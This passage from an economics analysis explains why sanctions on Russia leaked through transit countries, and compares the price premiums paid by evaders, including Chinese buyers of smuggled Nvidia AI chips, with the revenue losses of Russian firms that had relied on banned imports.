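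Russia's circumstances also favored leakage. It was fighting a war and badly needed many of the goods, it shared a customs union with several transit countries, and two of its biggest trading partners, China and Turkey, refused to join the ban. If both had joined, far fewer routes would have stayed open.

The two penalties differ more clearly in how evasion affects what buyers pay. Russian buyers who got round the sanctions usually paid more than they would have without them, as did Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, whereas getting round a tariff saves money. The premium was far higher for the newest AI servers than for most goods sold to Russia, which fits the fact that Nvidia's best chips have no close substitute. Egorov and colleagues also found that, despite the rerouting, Russian firms that had relied on banned imports lost 14 percent of their revenue, and those in science and technology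 lost about 20 percent.
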